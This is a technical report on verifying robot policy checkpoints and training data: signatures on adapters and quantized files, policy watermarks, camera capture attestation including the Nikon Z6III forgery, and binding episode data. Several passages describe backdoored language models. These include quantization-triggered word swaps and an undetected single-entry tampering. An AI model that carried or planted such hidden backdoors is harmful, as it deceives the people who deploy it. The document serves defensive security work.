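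An adapter leaves the base model's files unchanged, so the base's signature stays valid. The adapter needs its own signature, and a user should check both, but the two signatures don't show that the files belong together. The adapter configuration in *Upload policy weights, train config and readme*, a commit to a robot policy's repository, gives the base as "lerobot/smolvla_base", which is the name of a repository whose files can change. An attacker could supply an older signed version of the base, and the robot would run a combination that nobody had tested.

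The adapter's publisher can prevent this by adding a text file with the base's root digest to the adapter folder before signing it. The robot's software would then have to compare that digest with the digest of the base it loads. The user must still trust the adapter's publisher, because a malicious adapter can add a backdoor to a genuine base.

Robot owners can also merge an adapter into the base by computing W′ once and saving it. According to *peft training*, an unofficial copy of LeRobot's guide, merged models load faster but cannot be "un-merged". Neither the base's signature nor the adapter's covers the merged file. But merging is arithmetic with no random steps, so a user who has the signed base and adapter can repeat it and compare the results. Those results may not match exactly if the processors round differently, so the easiest solution is probably for users to merge their own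 copy.

### Quantized copies

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. Many formats divide the weights into blocks and store a whole-number code for each weight and one scale for each block. With a scale of 0.02, the weight 0.137 gets the code 7, which decodes to 0.14. Quantization software looks for the scale that gives the smallest error across the block. It may also use calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model runs on sample inputs.

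Since this involves no training, a third party should be able to repeat it and get the same file. Software distributors already do something similar. In tests of Debian, a Linux system, more than 96% of packages are identical when built twice under different conditions.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this is possible for quantized language models. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Two had no weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai checked one file from each under a "recorded-inputs protocol". A file could pass only if its publisher disclosed the full-precision weights, the quantization software's version and build environment, and any calibration data.

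| What the publisher disclosed | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights, there or in the base model's repository, and any calibration data | 148 |
| The same, with the full-precision weights in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or floating-point setting of the build | 0 |
| Everything the protocol requires | 0 |

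Liu and Tsai estimate that a verifier willing to guess the build environment could reproduce at least three of the 198 files, and they do not conclude from the 0 out of 198 result that the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. They found that this information was missing from the places they searched, but they don't claim that publishers lacked it. For 44 of the files, they did not establish that the environment affects the result.

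### Reproducing eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher, who discloses more than most. Each repository had a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a Qwen language model. They compared only the digests of the weights, because the software writes local file paths into the metadata.

Liu and Tsai reproduced one of the eight files using only the inputs on the model card. They then added two missing inputs: a compiler setting and the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. The card gave only the name of a standard 4-bit format, but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision, so they read the actual recipe from the published file. With both inputs, they reproduced seven of the eight files on an x86 computer and five on an arm64 computer.

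The 4-bit version of the largest model failed on both processors. It came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its code to the processor of the computer that builds it. The best attempt matched 170 of the model's 339 tensors (blocks of weights). The other two failures on arm64 were harmless. In one tensor of each file, the two processors stored different codes for blocks that contained only zeros.

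The compiler setting controls how the processor rounds a × b + c. It can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both in one step and round once. Suppose it keeps two digits and calculates 1.4 × 1.6 + 0.12:

```
two steps:  1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24 → 2.2     2.2 + 0.12 = 2.32 → 2.3
one step:   1.4 × 1.6 + 0.12 = 2.36 → 2.4
```

A tiny difference like this can make the software choose a different scale for a block, which changes the stored bytes. In a separate test, Liu and Tsai quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter model into four formats. With default settings, x86 and arm64 machines produced different files for three of the four formats. When they turned off one-step rounding with the option `-ffp-contract=off`, the files matched in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

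Calibration data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's data from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. Quantizing the model with their version changed 141 of its 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself and sign its digest.

A near match with a rebuilt file doesn't rule out tampering. Honest builds of the 1.5-billion-parameter model differed in only 0.22% of weights, but Liu and Tsai calculated that an attacker could hide about two million small changes within such differences. They also altered the entry for a single word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the change.

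Checking a random sample of blocks doesn't solve this either because, as with sampled training updates, a small sample can miss a few changes. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them were altered, the verifier would need to check about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block.

An exact match is much stronger evidence, but it only shows that someone quantized the source correctly, and the source itself may be malicious. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), translation models never confused "friend" and "foe" in tests at full precision, but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after quantization. Reproducing the quantized file would not reveal this attack, but it should reveal the one in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), which adds a backdoor by changing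 how the software rounds.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of all the inputs. Others could then rebuild the file and post their results in a public log. Sharif's draft standard already has a record for quantized models, with digests of the source, the result and the software. According to Liu and Tsai, it does not require the calibration data or enough detail to recreate the build environment.

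### Policies compressed to run on a robot

Some robots also use llama.cpp. In *EdgeVLN*, Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) compressed a navigation model with 8 billion parameters from 16.06 GB to 7.94 GB and ran it with llama.cpp on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots. Its success rate in simulation barely changed, from 57.69% to 57.31%. Compiler settings probably affect the compressed file too, although nobody seems to have tested that. Rebuilding the file exactly would also require the tools that Jonna and colleagues used to convert the model's vision part.

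Watching the robot cannot replace comparing the checkpoint's bytes, because identical models take different paths on different hardware. One changed action leads to a different next image. Jonna and colleagues tested every version on the same GPU for this reason.

Other methods for compressing policies need more inputs. In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) reduced the policies π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7 to about 2 bits per weight. They first quantized each policy using human demonstrations, ran that version 256 times in simulation, and used the situations it encountered to quantize the original again. They then adjusted the scales and decoding tables with 768 training updates. On a real arm, the compressed π₀.₅ succeeded in 58 of 75 trials and the original in 59. To reproduce the compressed file, someone else would need the simulation data and have to repeat the training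 exactly.

*ASENA* (2026) describes quantizing a humanoid robot's policy to 8 bits with NVIDIA's tools. Some versions also reduced the model's output vocabulary from 152,596 entries to 768. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's quantization on ordinary processors, so their results may not apply to NVIDIA's tools.

No one seems to have counted how many compressed robot policies come with enough information to rebuild them, or published an attempt to rebuild one exactly. The 0 out of 198 and seven out of eight results are for language models and don't give a rate for robots. Robot owners can avoid the problem by checking the lab's signature on the full-precision policy, compressing it themselves and signing the result with their own key. If the lab signs and publishes a compressed version itself, users at least don't have to trust anyone new.

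### Watermarks in a policy's random noise

A watermark is a hidden pattern that its owner can detect with a secret key. Unlike a signature, it can survive changes to the weights.

Policies such as π₀.₅ start each short sequence of actions from random numbers, which the model turns into movements. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, hide their watermark in those numbers. For some sequences, the owner's software replaces the usual noise z with

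```
z′ = √(1 − β²) × z + β × r
```

where r is noise generated from the secret key and β is the strength of the mark. Both z and r have a variance of 1, and so does the mixture, since (1 − β²) + β² = 1. The new noise therefore looks like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. In the main experiments β was 1, so the key alone determined the noise in up to five sequences per episode.

To test a suspect robot, the owner records the commands that reach its motors. The owner then searches for the noise that would make the original model produce those commands, and measures how closely it matches r. The same calculation with 32 decoy keys shows what score a wrong key gets. For each episode, the final score is

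```
Z = (owner's score − average decoy score) / standard deviation of decoy scores
```

The owner sums Z over several episodes and compares the total with a threshold, which is set from the decoy keys so that about 1% of wrong keys would pass.

Liu and colleagues tested two models on two sets of simulated tasks. With 16 episodes, they detected the watermark every time in all four combinations of model and task set. The robots' success rates changed by −4 to +7 percentage points. On policies without a watermark, the false-positive rate was at most 1% in three combinations but reached 2.4% in the fourth.

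| Change to the policy or its actions | Detection rate at the 1% threshold |
|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 100% with 16 episodes |
| 8-bit quantization | 94% to 100% with 16 episodes |
| Pruning, which removes small weights | 56% to 100% with 16 episodes |
| Strongest smoothing or added jitter | Below 20% in the worst combination, even with 64 episodes |

The watermark also disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained a new policy to imitate the marked one's actions, leaving detection no better than chance.

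This watermark is in the program that generates the noise, not in the weights. Running an open checkpoint with ordinary noise leaves no watermark, so the method cannot trace policies shared on a hub. It is useful for a company that sells access to a policy while keeping the weights and the noise generator hidden.

### Detecting a watermark on video

*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes a watermark that an auditor can detect by filming the robot. It works with policies that add random noise to each action. The owner generates this noise from a secret seed and filters it so that most of its energy is in a secret frequency band.

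The auditor, who also has the seed, regenerates the noise w and compares it with the observed movement g. For each frequency f in the band, the auditor computes

```
|C(f)| = |S_wg(f)| / √( S_ww(f) × S_gg(f) )
```

S_wg measures how strongly the noise and the movement vary together, while S_ww and S_gg measure the strength of each. The result is between 0 and 1. A robot's weight and motors change the size and timing of its movements, but this effect cancels out in the formula if it is steady and linear. The auditor also tries different speeds for the policy, because the camera and the robot have separate clocks.

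Amir and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot with a motion-capture system, using 40 recordings with the watermark and 40 without. Each recording lasted 50 seconds, or about 1,000 decisions by the policy. Detection was reliable, and nearly perfect on video of simulated robots, including a two-legged runner. A simpler watermark made of sine waves was about as easy to detect, but it also gave high scores with the wrong key.

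These tests measured how well the scores separated marked from unmarked robots, but they didn't set a threshold for accusing anyone. Even if none of 40 unmarked recordings caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. An auditor would need many more recordings before using the method in a legal dispute.

Detection still worked when Amir and colleagues removed 200 readings from onboard sensor data, and when they shifted the viewpoint of the motion-capture data by up to about 60 degrees. But detection on video requires a clear view, and the method doesn't work on policies without random noise.

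A thief who found the secret band could filter it out. Amir and colleagues argue that this would also damage the robot's normal movements, but they advise owners to choose a band that the policy mostly doesn't use, where filtering would do less damage. Liu and colleagues tried such a filter on a simpler sine-wave mark, but not on Amir and colleagues' method. For π₀.₅, the detection rate from one episode fell from 82% to 17%, with only modest changes to the actions.

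### A watermark in the weights

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to watermark the weights of open checkpoints by fine-tuning the policy on camera images that contain a hidden message. To check a suspect policy, the owner needs access to its internal components in order to temporarily replace two of them with a specially trained detector.

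In simulated tasks, the detector's average confidence was at least 99.7% for marked policies and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones. Confidence for marked policies stayed close to 100% after further fine-tuning and after 4-bit quantization, although quantization reduced the policy's success rate from 96.8% to 86.4%.

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the detector's design. A simpler detector gave 98% confidence that an official, unmarked model had the watermark. A dishonest owner might train a detector to recognize a competitor's policy and then claim to have watermarked that policy. An honest owner could help counter that suspicion by publishing the detector's digest in a dated public log before the disputed policy appears.

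### Ancestry and exact bytes

Suppose a lab tests 1,000 policies for its watermark, and five of them are copies. If the test finds all five and has a false-positive rate of 1%, it will also flag about ten unrelated policies, so about a third of the matches will be real. The lab can set a stricter threshold, but it then needs good evidence about very rare errors. Liu and colleagues measured a rate of one wrong key in 1,000. Their figures of one in a million and one in a billion come from a fitted curve, and they state that their results are not a cryptographic proof.

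Comparing SHA-256 digests has no such error rate in practice, but the comparison fails after any change, even a harmless one. A watermark can help a lab investigate a suspected copy. However, a watermark that survives ordinary fine-tuning may also survive fine-tuning that adds a backdoor, so a robot should not rely on it to decide whether to accept a policy.

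## Can a camera prove that a recording came from its sensor?

Signatures on datasets, checkpoints and training records are applied to files already on a computer, so they cannot show whether a robot video came from a camera, an older recording or an image generator. Capture attestation is meant to fill this gap by having the camera, or a chip inside it, sign the image data as a claim that they came from its own sensor. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from photography, where several manufacturers already sell signing cameras.

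If the camera's key has stayed secret, a valid signature shows which device signed the image. It shows that the image came from that device's sensor only if nothing else could have supplied pixels to the signing program.

### Where the signing happens

A camera sensor measures light as raw numbers, usually for only one color at each pixel. An image processor fills in the missing colors, a step called demosaicing, and adjusts the brightness. An encoder compresses the result, and the operating system passes it to an application. Any component that handles the image before signing can change it, and the signature on the changed image will still be valid.

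| Where the signing happens | What the verifier has to trust | How an attacker could get a false image signed |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The application, the operating system, and the camera with its firmware and connections | Give the application a fake camera stream |
| Camera firmware | All the firmware, the processor and the connection to the sensor | Find a camera mode that accepts an image from somewhere else |
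| Camera module | The chips and firmware inside the module | Open the module and replace the sensor |
| Sensor | The sensor chip, and whatever later turns its raw data into a viewable image | Attack the chip itself, or the later processing |

In all four cases, the verifier must also trust the manufacturer that certifies the keys, and an attacker can point the camera at a screen.

Signing in an application is the easiest to add because it needs no new hardware. Succinct's *Architecture* describes ZCAM, a toolkit for phone apps that take signed photos. The signing key is in the phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple devices, and the phone supplies an attestation for the key. The Secure Enclave signs whatever the app sends it, so an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to replace the camera's image with a generated one and have it signed.

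A LeRobot user would be in a weaker position. Free software can make a video file appear to a laptop as a webcam feed, so a recording program that signed its input would sign the file's footage as if it came from a camera.

### C2PA manifests

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the most widely used format for signed photos and videos. Leica, Sony and Nikon use it in cameras and Google uses it in the Pixel 10 phones, as Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*, notes. A C2PA manifest is a signed record that normally travels inside the image file. In simplified form, it looks like this:

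```
assertions:  camera model, capture time, edits made
claim:       hash of each assertion, hash of the image data
signature:   Sign(private key, claim), with the signer's certificate
```

A verifier checks this manifest much like an OMS manifest, but it covers one image or video instead of a folder of files. A program that edits the photo can add a second manifest, which lists the edits and refers to the first one.

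C2PA specifies the manifest format but not where signing happens. A camera, an editing program and a website can all produce valid manifests, so a downloader has to check who signed and what they claimed. Apple (2026) criticizes C2PA-based systems for attaching their records after capture. Someone could compromise any step in the editing chain without a viewer being able to tell.

### The Nikon Z6III

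Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in firmware 2.00, released on August 27, 2025. The company called the feature a beta, but any owner could register for it and load a certificate onto the camera.

Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign an image it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes the method:

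1. Horshack wrote "Hacked by Horshack!" in a graphics program and photographed it with a second Z6III that had no certificate.
2. He moved the memory card to the certified camera and selected the photo as the first half of a multiple exposure, a mode that combines two shots.
3. He took the second shot with the lens cap on, which added only black.
4. The certified camera combined the two and signed the result. An online verification tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group, accepted it.

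Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4 and suspended the service, so owners could no longer get new certificates. But a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate.

In the weeks after the first report, Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an image that no camera had taken. He generated a picture of a pug flying an airplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and inserted it into a genuine file from his uncertified camera. The certified camera then signed it through the same multiple-exposure mode. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the result was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, so it had none of the glare or pixel patterns that a photo of a screen might show.

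Nikon then told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. That was the right response, but it also removed the proof of origin from honest photographers' images. A similar fault in a camera used for robot data could invalidate thousands of genuine demonstrations along with the forgeries.

Images signed with a revoked certificate still passed many checks because the available validation tools did not look for revocation by default, even though C2PA's software library includes code to do so. When Horshack turned the revocation check on, his images failed, as they should. He asked the developers of c2patool, a common open-source verifier, to make the check automatic.

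The firmware signed the output of its multiple-exposure mode, which could take input from a memory card, and the validation tools then ignored the revocation. Nobody broke the cryptography or stole a key. PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could either reject unsigned inputs in that mode or stop signing multiple exposures. The second option seems safer because the firmware would have fewer cases to handle correctly. Robot cameras usually have fewer modes than professional cameras, which leaves fewer places for this kind of mistake.

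The service does not appear to have returned. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) described it as still disabled on August 25, 2026. Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the camera in October, but the change list in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) does not mention C2PA or signing multiple exposures.

### A separate camera module

A designer can avoid this kind of fault by keeping the rest of the camera's software away from the image until the signature is complete. In *ProvCam*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a camera module that does this for video. The module contains its entire trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the proof to be reliable. According to the project's documentation, the device's main operating system is outside it. An intruder with full control of that operating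 system could delete a video or refuse to record one, but could not get the module to sign a different one.

ProvCam protects both the sensor's raw output and the steps that process it into the finished video. This matters for robots because a policy trains on the finished video.

Liu, Yao and colleagues built a complete prototype on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. They measured its performance while it recorded, and describe the effect on latency and throughput as negligible and the extra energy use as small. The additional hardware has a moderate cost, though a small one compared with that of a device's main processor. Existing camera software needs no changes, so a robot's recording program could probably use such a module as an ordinary camera, provided it also saved the proof.

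*FrameProv*, an earlier design, shows how a very small component can sign a whole video. *FrameProv* (2020) places the component beside the sensor in a tamper-evident package. It first creates an initial frame that contains the camera's details, its public key and the time. It then links each frame to the one before:

```
frame 1′ = frame 1 with H(initial frame) added as a row of pixels
frame 2′ = frame 2 with H(frame 1′) added as a row of pixels
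...
s = Sign(private key, H(frame n′) ‖ n ‖ frame rate)
```

If someone changes, removes or reorders a frame, the next frame's hash no longer matches. The component therefore needs only one signature for the entire recording, and including the frame count in the signed data prevents anyone from cutting off the end without detection.

Someone who opens the package and connects another video source to the component could still get a valid signature, so an investigator who wants to be certain has to inspect the package for damage. A court might arrange an inspection for one important video, but a curator who merges datasets from hundreds of homes cannot arrange one for every camera.

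### Apple Reference Image

Apple moved signing into the sensor with Reference Image, a mode it introduced in September 2026 for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. The photographer has to turn the mode on.

Raw sensor data are not a viewable photo, so a signature on them alone does not help most viewers. Apple therefore divides the process into a signed "digital negative", which the phone creates, and a viewable image, which Apple's servers develop from it. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the phone's two signatures as follows, with the symbols slightly simplified:

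```
s₁ = Sign(sensor key, R ‖ h)
s₂ = Sign(Secure Enclave key, H(s₁) ‖ M)
```

R is the array of raw pixels, and h is a digest of the timestamp and device information. M is information that does not come from the sensor, such as the zoom setting and focal length.

The sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. In Reference mode, it restarts into a state in which its firmware cannot modify the pixels, then signs them before the phone's operating system receives them. An attacker who controls the operating system, or who sends false data over the connection from the sensor, cannot produce the sensor's signature, s₁.

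The second signature covers a hash of the first, which prevents an attacker from combining one photo's pixels with another's focal length. The focal length would also matter for robot data, since a wrong value can make an object appear nearer or farther than it was.

An attacker might also try to combine a sensor from one phone with a Secure Enclave from another. To prevent this, Apple lists the two public keys together in a device manifest, which it signs during manufacturing. The servers later check that both signatures belong to the same phone.

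Phone clocks are easy to change, so Apple uses its own timestamp service. The phone requests a signed timestamp every 15 minutes on average, keeps the latest one, and requests another after taking a photo. The capture must have happened between the two, and the interval is longer if the phone is offline. According to Rechsteiner, if the servers cannot verify the earlier timestamp, they use March 31, 2026 instead, because the feature did not exist before then.

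These times are useful for detecting an old photo but far too coarse to match a video frame to a robot's joint readings, since frames at 30 per second are only 33 milliseconds apart.

#### Developing the negative

When the user asks for a viewable image, the phone uploads the complete digital negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers with attested software. The servers do the following:

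1. They verify both signatures, the timestamps and the link between the sensor and the Secure Enclave.
2. A neural network calculates a confidence score for whether the raw data have the physical properties of a real Apple sensor.
3. They demosaic the image, adjust its tones and compress it as a JPEG.
4. Apple's signing service checks for revocation and signs the JPEG with two algorithms, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87. The second is designed to resist quantum computers.

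The phone moves the negative to its deleted photos, where it disappears after 30 days unless the user saves it. Anyone who wants to repeat the development later needs that saved copy.

The verifier now has to trust the servers' software too. Apple publishes the software for inspection and records each version in a public log. Husain and Nguyen point out that an attestation identifies a program but does not prove what the program does. They built two small servers that imitate the relevant checks. Both returned identical JPEGs for 27 photos and passed verification, but one secretly kept data from each photo.

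What it kept was a gradient, the set of numbers that a neural network uses to adjust its weights. For one neuron in the network's first layer, the gradient of the weights equals the gradient of the bias (a constant added to the neuron's input) multiplied by the input image x. Dividing one by the other recovers the image:

```
x = (gradient of the weights) / (gradient of the bias)
```

Husain and Nguyen recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photo almost exactly. The hidden step added 3 to 57 milliseconds, depending on file size. They tested their own servers, not Apple's, and do not claim that Apple keeps or trains on these images.

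Their result concerns privacy, but the same reasoning applies to authenticity. A valid attestation shows which approved program processed the raw image, but it would still be valid if that program had a fault like Nikon's. Outsiders have to examine the program to find such a fault, and Husain and Nguyen cite earlier researchers who could not reproduce Apple's released programs from the published source code.

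#### Revocation and anonymity

*Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's description of how it revokes and checks photos. Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. To do this, it keeps a private record of which photo identifiers belong to which sensor. An iPhone or Mac checks each photo against a revocation list stored on the device, so nobody learns which photo the user is viewing. This makes checking a normal part of viewing a reference image, unlike in the tools that accepted Nikon's revoked certificates.

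A reader of Schneier's blog objected that an attacker could break into a journalist's phone to make Apple revoke all the photos taken with it. The same attack could remove an honest contributor's demonstrations from a robot dataset.

Every finished image has the same Apple signature, which protects photographers who work in dangerous places. Schneier writes that the system can also verify that several images came from one iPhone, but Apple states that an outside observer cannot determine this for any pair of images. Curators of robot data would often want to know which recordings came from the same camera. If they could see that 5,000 episodes came from only three cameras, they could detect a contributor using many accounts. A system for robots might give each camera a pseudonym that stays the same within one dataset and changes in the next.

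Apple describes the feature for photographs, not video. At launch it was unavailable in China, and owners in the European Union could view reference images but not capture them (MacRumors, *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity*, 2026).

### Why compression breaks the signature

Suppose a camera on a robot signs every raw frame. At 1920 by 1080 pixels and 10 bits per pixel, one frame takes about 2.6 MB. A 20-second episode at 30 frames per second takes 1.6 GB, and 50 such episodes take 78 GB. The compressed video in the earlier 50-episode example dataset takes 200 MB.

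LeRobot compresses the frames on the recording computer, and a curator may shrink them further. Compression changes nearly every pixel value slightly, so the decoded frames no longer match the hashes the camera signed. Three main methods can connect the signed original to the published copy.

#### Trusted processing

A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can verify the camera's signature, convert the video and sign the result, as Apple's servers do for photos. The conversion runs at close to normal speed, and the downloader only has to check a short signature. But the contributor must either upload the 78 GB raw recording, which is slow, or have a computer with a suitable TEE at home. The downloader must also trust the chip maker and the conversion program.

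ProvCam's approach avoids the upload by processing the video inside the camera module. If the module produced video at the resolution the dataset needs, the recording program could copy the compressed video into the dataset without re-encoding it. This is probably the most practical choice for robots, but the module would have to sign each episode separately because LeRobot joins many episodes into one file.

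#### Zero-knowledge proofs of edits

A contributor can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the published video is a resized and compressed version of a signed original, without uploading the original. VerITAS, a system from Stanford University, took about 13 minutes to prove edits to a 90 MB photo when the signer had computing power as limited as a camera's.

Proofs for video take far more computation. Eva, a 2024 research system, took about 2.4 hours on consumer hardware to produce a proof for a two-minute 1280 by 720 video, or about 72 times the video's length. At that rate, 50 episodes of 20 seconds each would take 20 hours for one camera, and many robots have two or three. A lab might accept this for a small test set, but a hobbyist would not leave a computer running for a day after each recording session.

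ZCAM uses a zero-knowledge proof that, according to Succinct, shows that the photo's signature is valid and that its key belongs to the app. Anyone checking the photo must still trust the phone's operating system to deliver a real camera image.

#### Signatures that allow certain edits

A recording can remain verifiable after some edits if the camera changes what it signs. If the camera signs a list of 600 frame hashes, a curator who reduces the recording from 30 frames per second to 10 can keep 200 frames and include the hashes of the other 400, which take 12.8 kB. A downloader hashes the 200 frames, adds the missing hashes and checks the signature. The same method works for cropping if the camera divides each frame into tiles and hashes them separately. It fails if the curator recompresses the frames.

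To allow for compression, the camera could sign approximate features of a frame, such as the average brightness of each region. The verifier would accept a copy whose features are close enough. This check takes very little computing, but it can miss small forgeries. Suppose each region is 40 by 40 pixels and the permitted difference is 10 brightness levels out of 255. An attacker could brighten a 10-by-10-pixel patch by 150 levels, and the region's average would change by only 150 × 100 / 1,600, or about 9.4 levels.

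A patch of that size could trigger a backdoor or hide the gap between a gripper and a cube. A stricter limit would detect it, but might also reject genuine videos after strong compression. Such signatures could help a curator find obvious substitutions, but they allow too much alteration for a policy that will control a robot near people.

| Method | What the downloader trusts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
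| Trusted processing | The hardware maker and the conversion program | Special hardware, and sometimes a large upload |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and its definition of permitted edits | About 72 times the length of the video with Eva |
| List of frame or tile hashes | The camera's signature | A few kilobytes, but no further compression |
| Approximate features | The choice of features and limits | Little computing, but small forgeries pass |

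Keeping the signed raw data for only a few randomly chosen episodes would take less storage, but it would be a partial check. A curator could ask for three of the 50, about 5 GB, and compare them with the published video. The contributor must keep all the raw data until the curator chooses, and must not know the choice in advance.

### Filming a screen

A sensor measures the light that reaches it, whether the light comes from a robot or from a monitor showing a video of one. If someone films the monitor, every component can work correctly and the signature will be valid. Horshack could have photographed the "Hacked by Horshack!" graphic with his certified Nikon and received a signature even if the firmware had no flaw.

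InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) notes that developers raised the same objection to Apple's system. Signing closer to the sensor does not help, because the deception happens in front of the lens. The timestamps don't help either, because they record when someone filmed the screen, not when the original scene took place.

Photos of screens often have reflections, unusual colors or moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when two pixel grids overlap. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, writes that specialized capture apps have checked for these signs for some time. Apple's confidence score indicates whether the data look like the output of a real Apple sensor, and a photo of a screen is also real sensor output. Apple has not stated whether the score includes a check for signs of a screen.

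Robot datasets may be easier to fake than news photographs. Their videos often have low resolution and strong compression, which remove fine patterns. A robot's camera also tends to stay in one place and view a small table, so a forger could put a monitor in front of it and adjust the lighting once for hundreds of episodes. A camera on the robot's wrist moves, but a forger could attach a small screen to the wrist too.

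A depth camera makes it harder to pass off a filmed screen as a real scene, because the screen is flat. Several cameras with different views also help, because the forger has to produce videos that agree with one another. A curator could ask the contributor to place a lamp in view and have it flash a random pattern that the curator sends just before recording. An old video would not contain the pattern, though a forger who can generate video quickly might add it. The curator could also compare the video with signed joint readings, but those readings need their own protection.

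### Use in robot data collection

No robot dataset or data-collection network appears to publish recordings with capture attestation, though one network, Robotin, plans to. To let downloaders verify a recording's origin, a publisher would need to provide signed recordings, the certificates for the cameras' keys, a program that checks them and an up-to-date revocation list.

Camera signatures are still hard to use in robot datasets. Most contributors use ordinary webcams, and the LeRobot format has no documented place for a camera's signature. An iPhone 18 Pro costs several times as much as the robot arms that many contributors own, and its Reference mode takes photos, not video.

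Some researchers collect demonstrations with an iPhone attached to a hand-held gripper. A contributor with a supported phone could take a reference image of the workspace before each session and publish it with the dataset. Unless the contributor had photographed a screen, the image would give a curator reasonable evidence that the workspace existed at about that time, but it would not connect the photo to the videos.

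A camera maker that wanted to support robot datasets could start with a webcam that compresses and signs its own video. LeRobot would have to store the compressed stream unchanged and keep each episode's signature in the metadata. Curators would have to check for revoked cameras before every training run, and again whenever a manufacturer announced a fault.

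## Can a correctly signed robot recording still be false?

A camera's signature covers only the video. A policy also learns from joint readings, commands, timestamps and labels, which come from other devices and people. A recording can be false even if every part has a valid signature, either because one part was wrong before it was signed or because the parts come from different episodes.

| Part of the recording | Usual source | How it can be wrong |
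|---|---|---|
| Video | Camera | It belongs to another episode |
| Joint states | Position sensors in the motors | The calibration is off, or other software changed the readings |
| Commands | Leader arm or policy | The motors received different ones |
| Timestamps | Recording program | The program calculated them instead of measuring them |
| Task label | Contributor, curator or AI model | It describes a different task |
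| Success mark | Contributor, reviewer or AI model | It is missing, or the robot failed |

LeRobot generates a frame's timestamp if the recording program does not supply one, according to a guide on Mintlify. OpenTau, a training library with a similar dataset format, generates the timestamp by dividing the frame number by the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, frame 90 gets a timestamp of 3.0 seconds even if the computer stalled and the frame arrived late. OpenTau can check that timestamps are evenly spaced, but this check cannot detect the delay because generated timestamps are always evenly spaced.

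Missing success marks cause a similar problem. When OpenTau prepares data for a model that predicts how well a task will go, it counts episodes without a mark as successful. A contributor could leave the mark off a failed episode and sign only true data, and OpenTau would then wrongly count the episode as a success.

### Binding the parts of an episode

Suppose a robot picks up a cube on its left in episode 3 and on its right in episode 4. The camera has signed both videos, and the arm has signed both sets of joint readings. If someone swaps the videos, all four signatures remain valid, but a policy trained on these episodes learns to reach left when it sees the cube on the right.

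In the LeRobot format, only the metadata connects an episode's numerical data to its video. Software such as Daft, a data-processing library, adds a row's timestamp to the episode's start time in the shared video file and loads the frame at that point. OpenTau can also load all of a dataset's video from another repository, and the dataset's publisher does not have to specify an exact revision of that repository.

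A contributor's signature over the whole dataset would reveal a swap by anyone else, but not one that the contributor made before signing. To prevent that, the devices have to bind their data together while they record. The recording program could begin each episode by computing

```
e = H(task label ‖ fresh random number)
```

and sending e to every device. For reading number k, the devices would then sign

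```
camera:  Sign(camera key, e ‖ k ‖ time ‖ H(frame))
arm:     Sign(arm key,    e ‖ k ‖ time ‖ joint readings ‖ command received)
```

A verifier would reject an episode if the values of e differed or the times did not line up. The label would be fixed before the robot moved. The arm would sign the command it received, which may differ from the one the program saved. A dishonest contributor could still send the same e to a camera filming one robot and to the arm of another. A curator could catch this by using the joint readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image and checking whether it appears there.

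Some formats already link each frame to other data. *Converted Robotics Dataset*, on Hugging Face, includes a table with a row for every video frame, listing its timestamp, the clock that produced the timestamp, and hashes. If the hashes cover the frames, a signature on that table would bind the images to their timestamps. The video-streaming service LiveKit lets a sender attach the exposure time and the arm's joint positions to each frame, but it offers this for aligning data, not for security.

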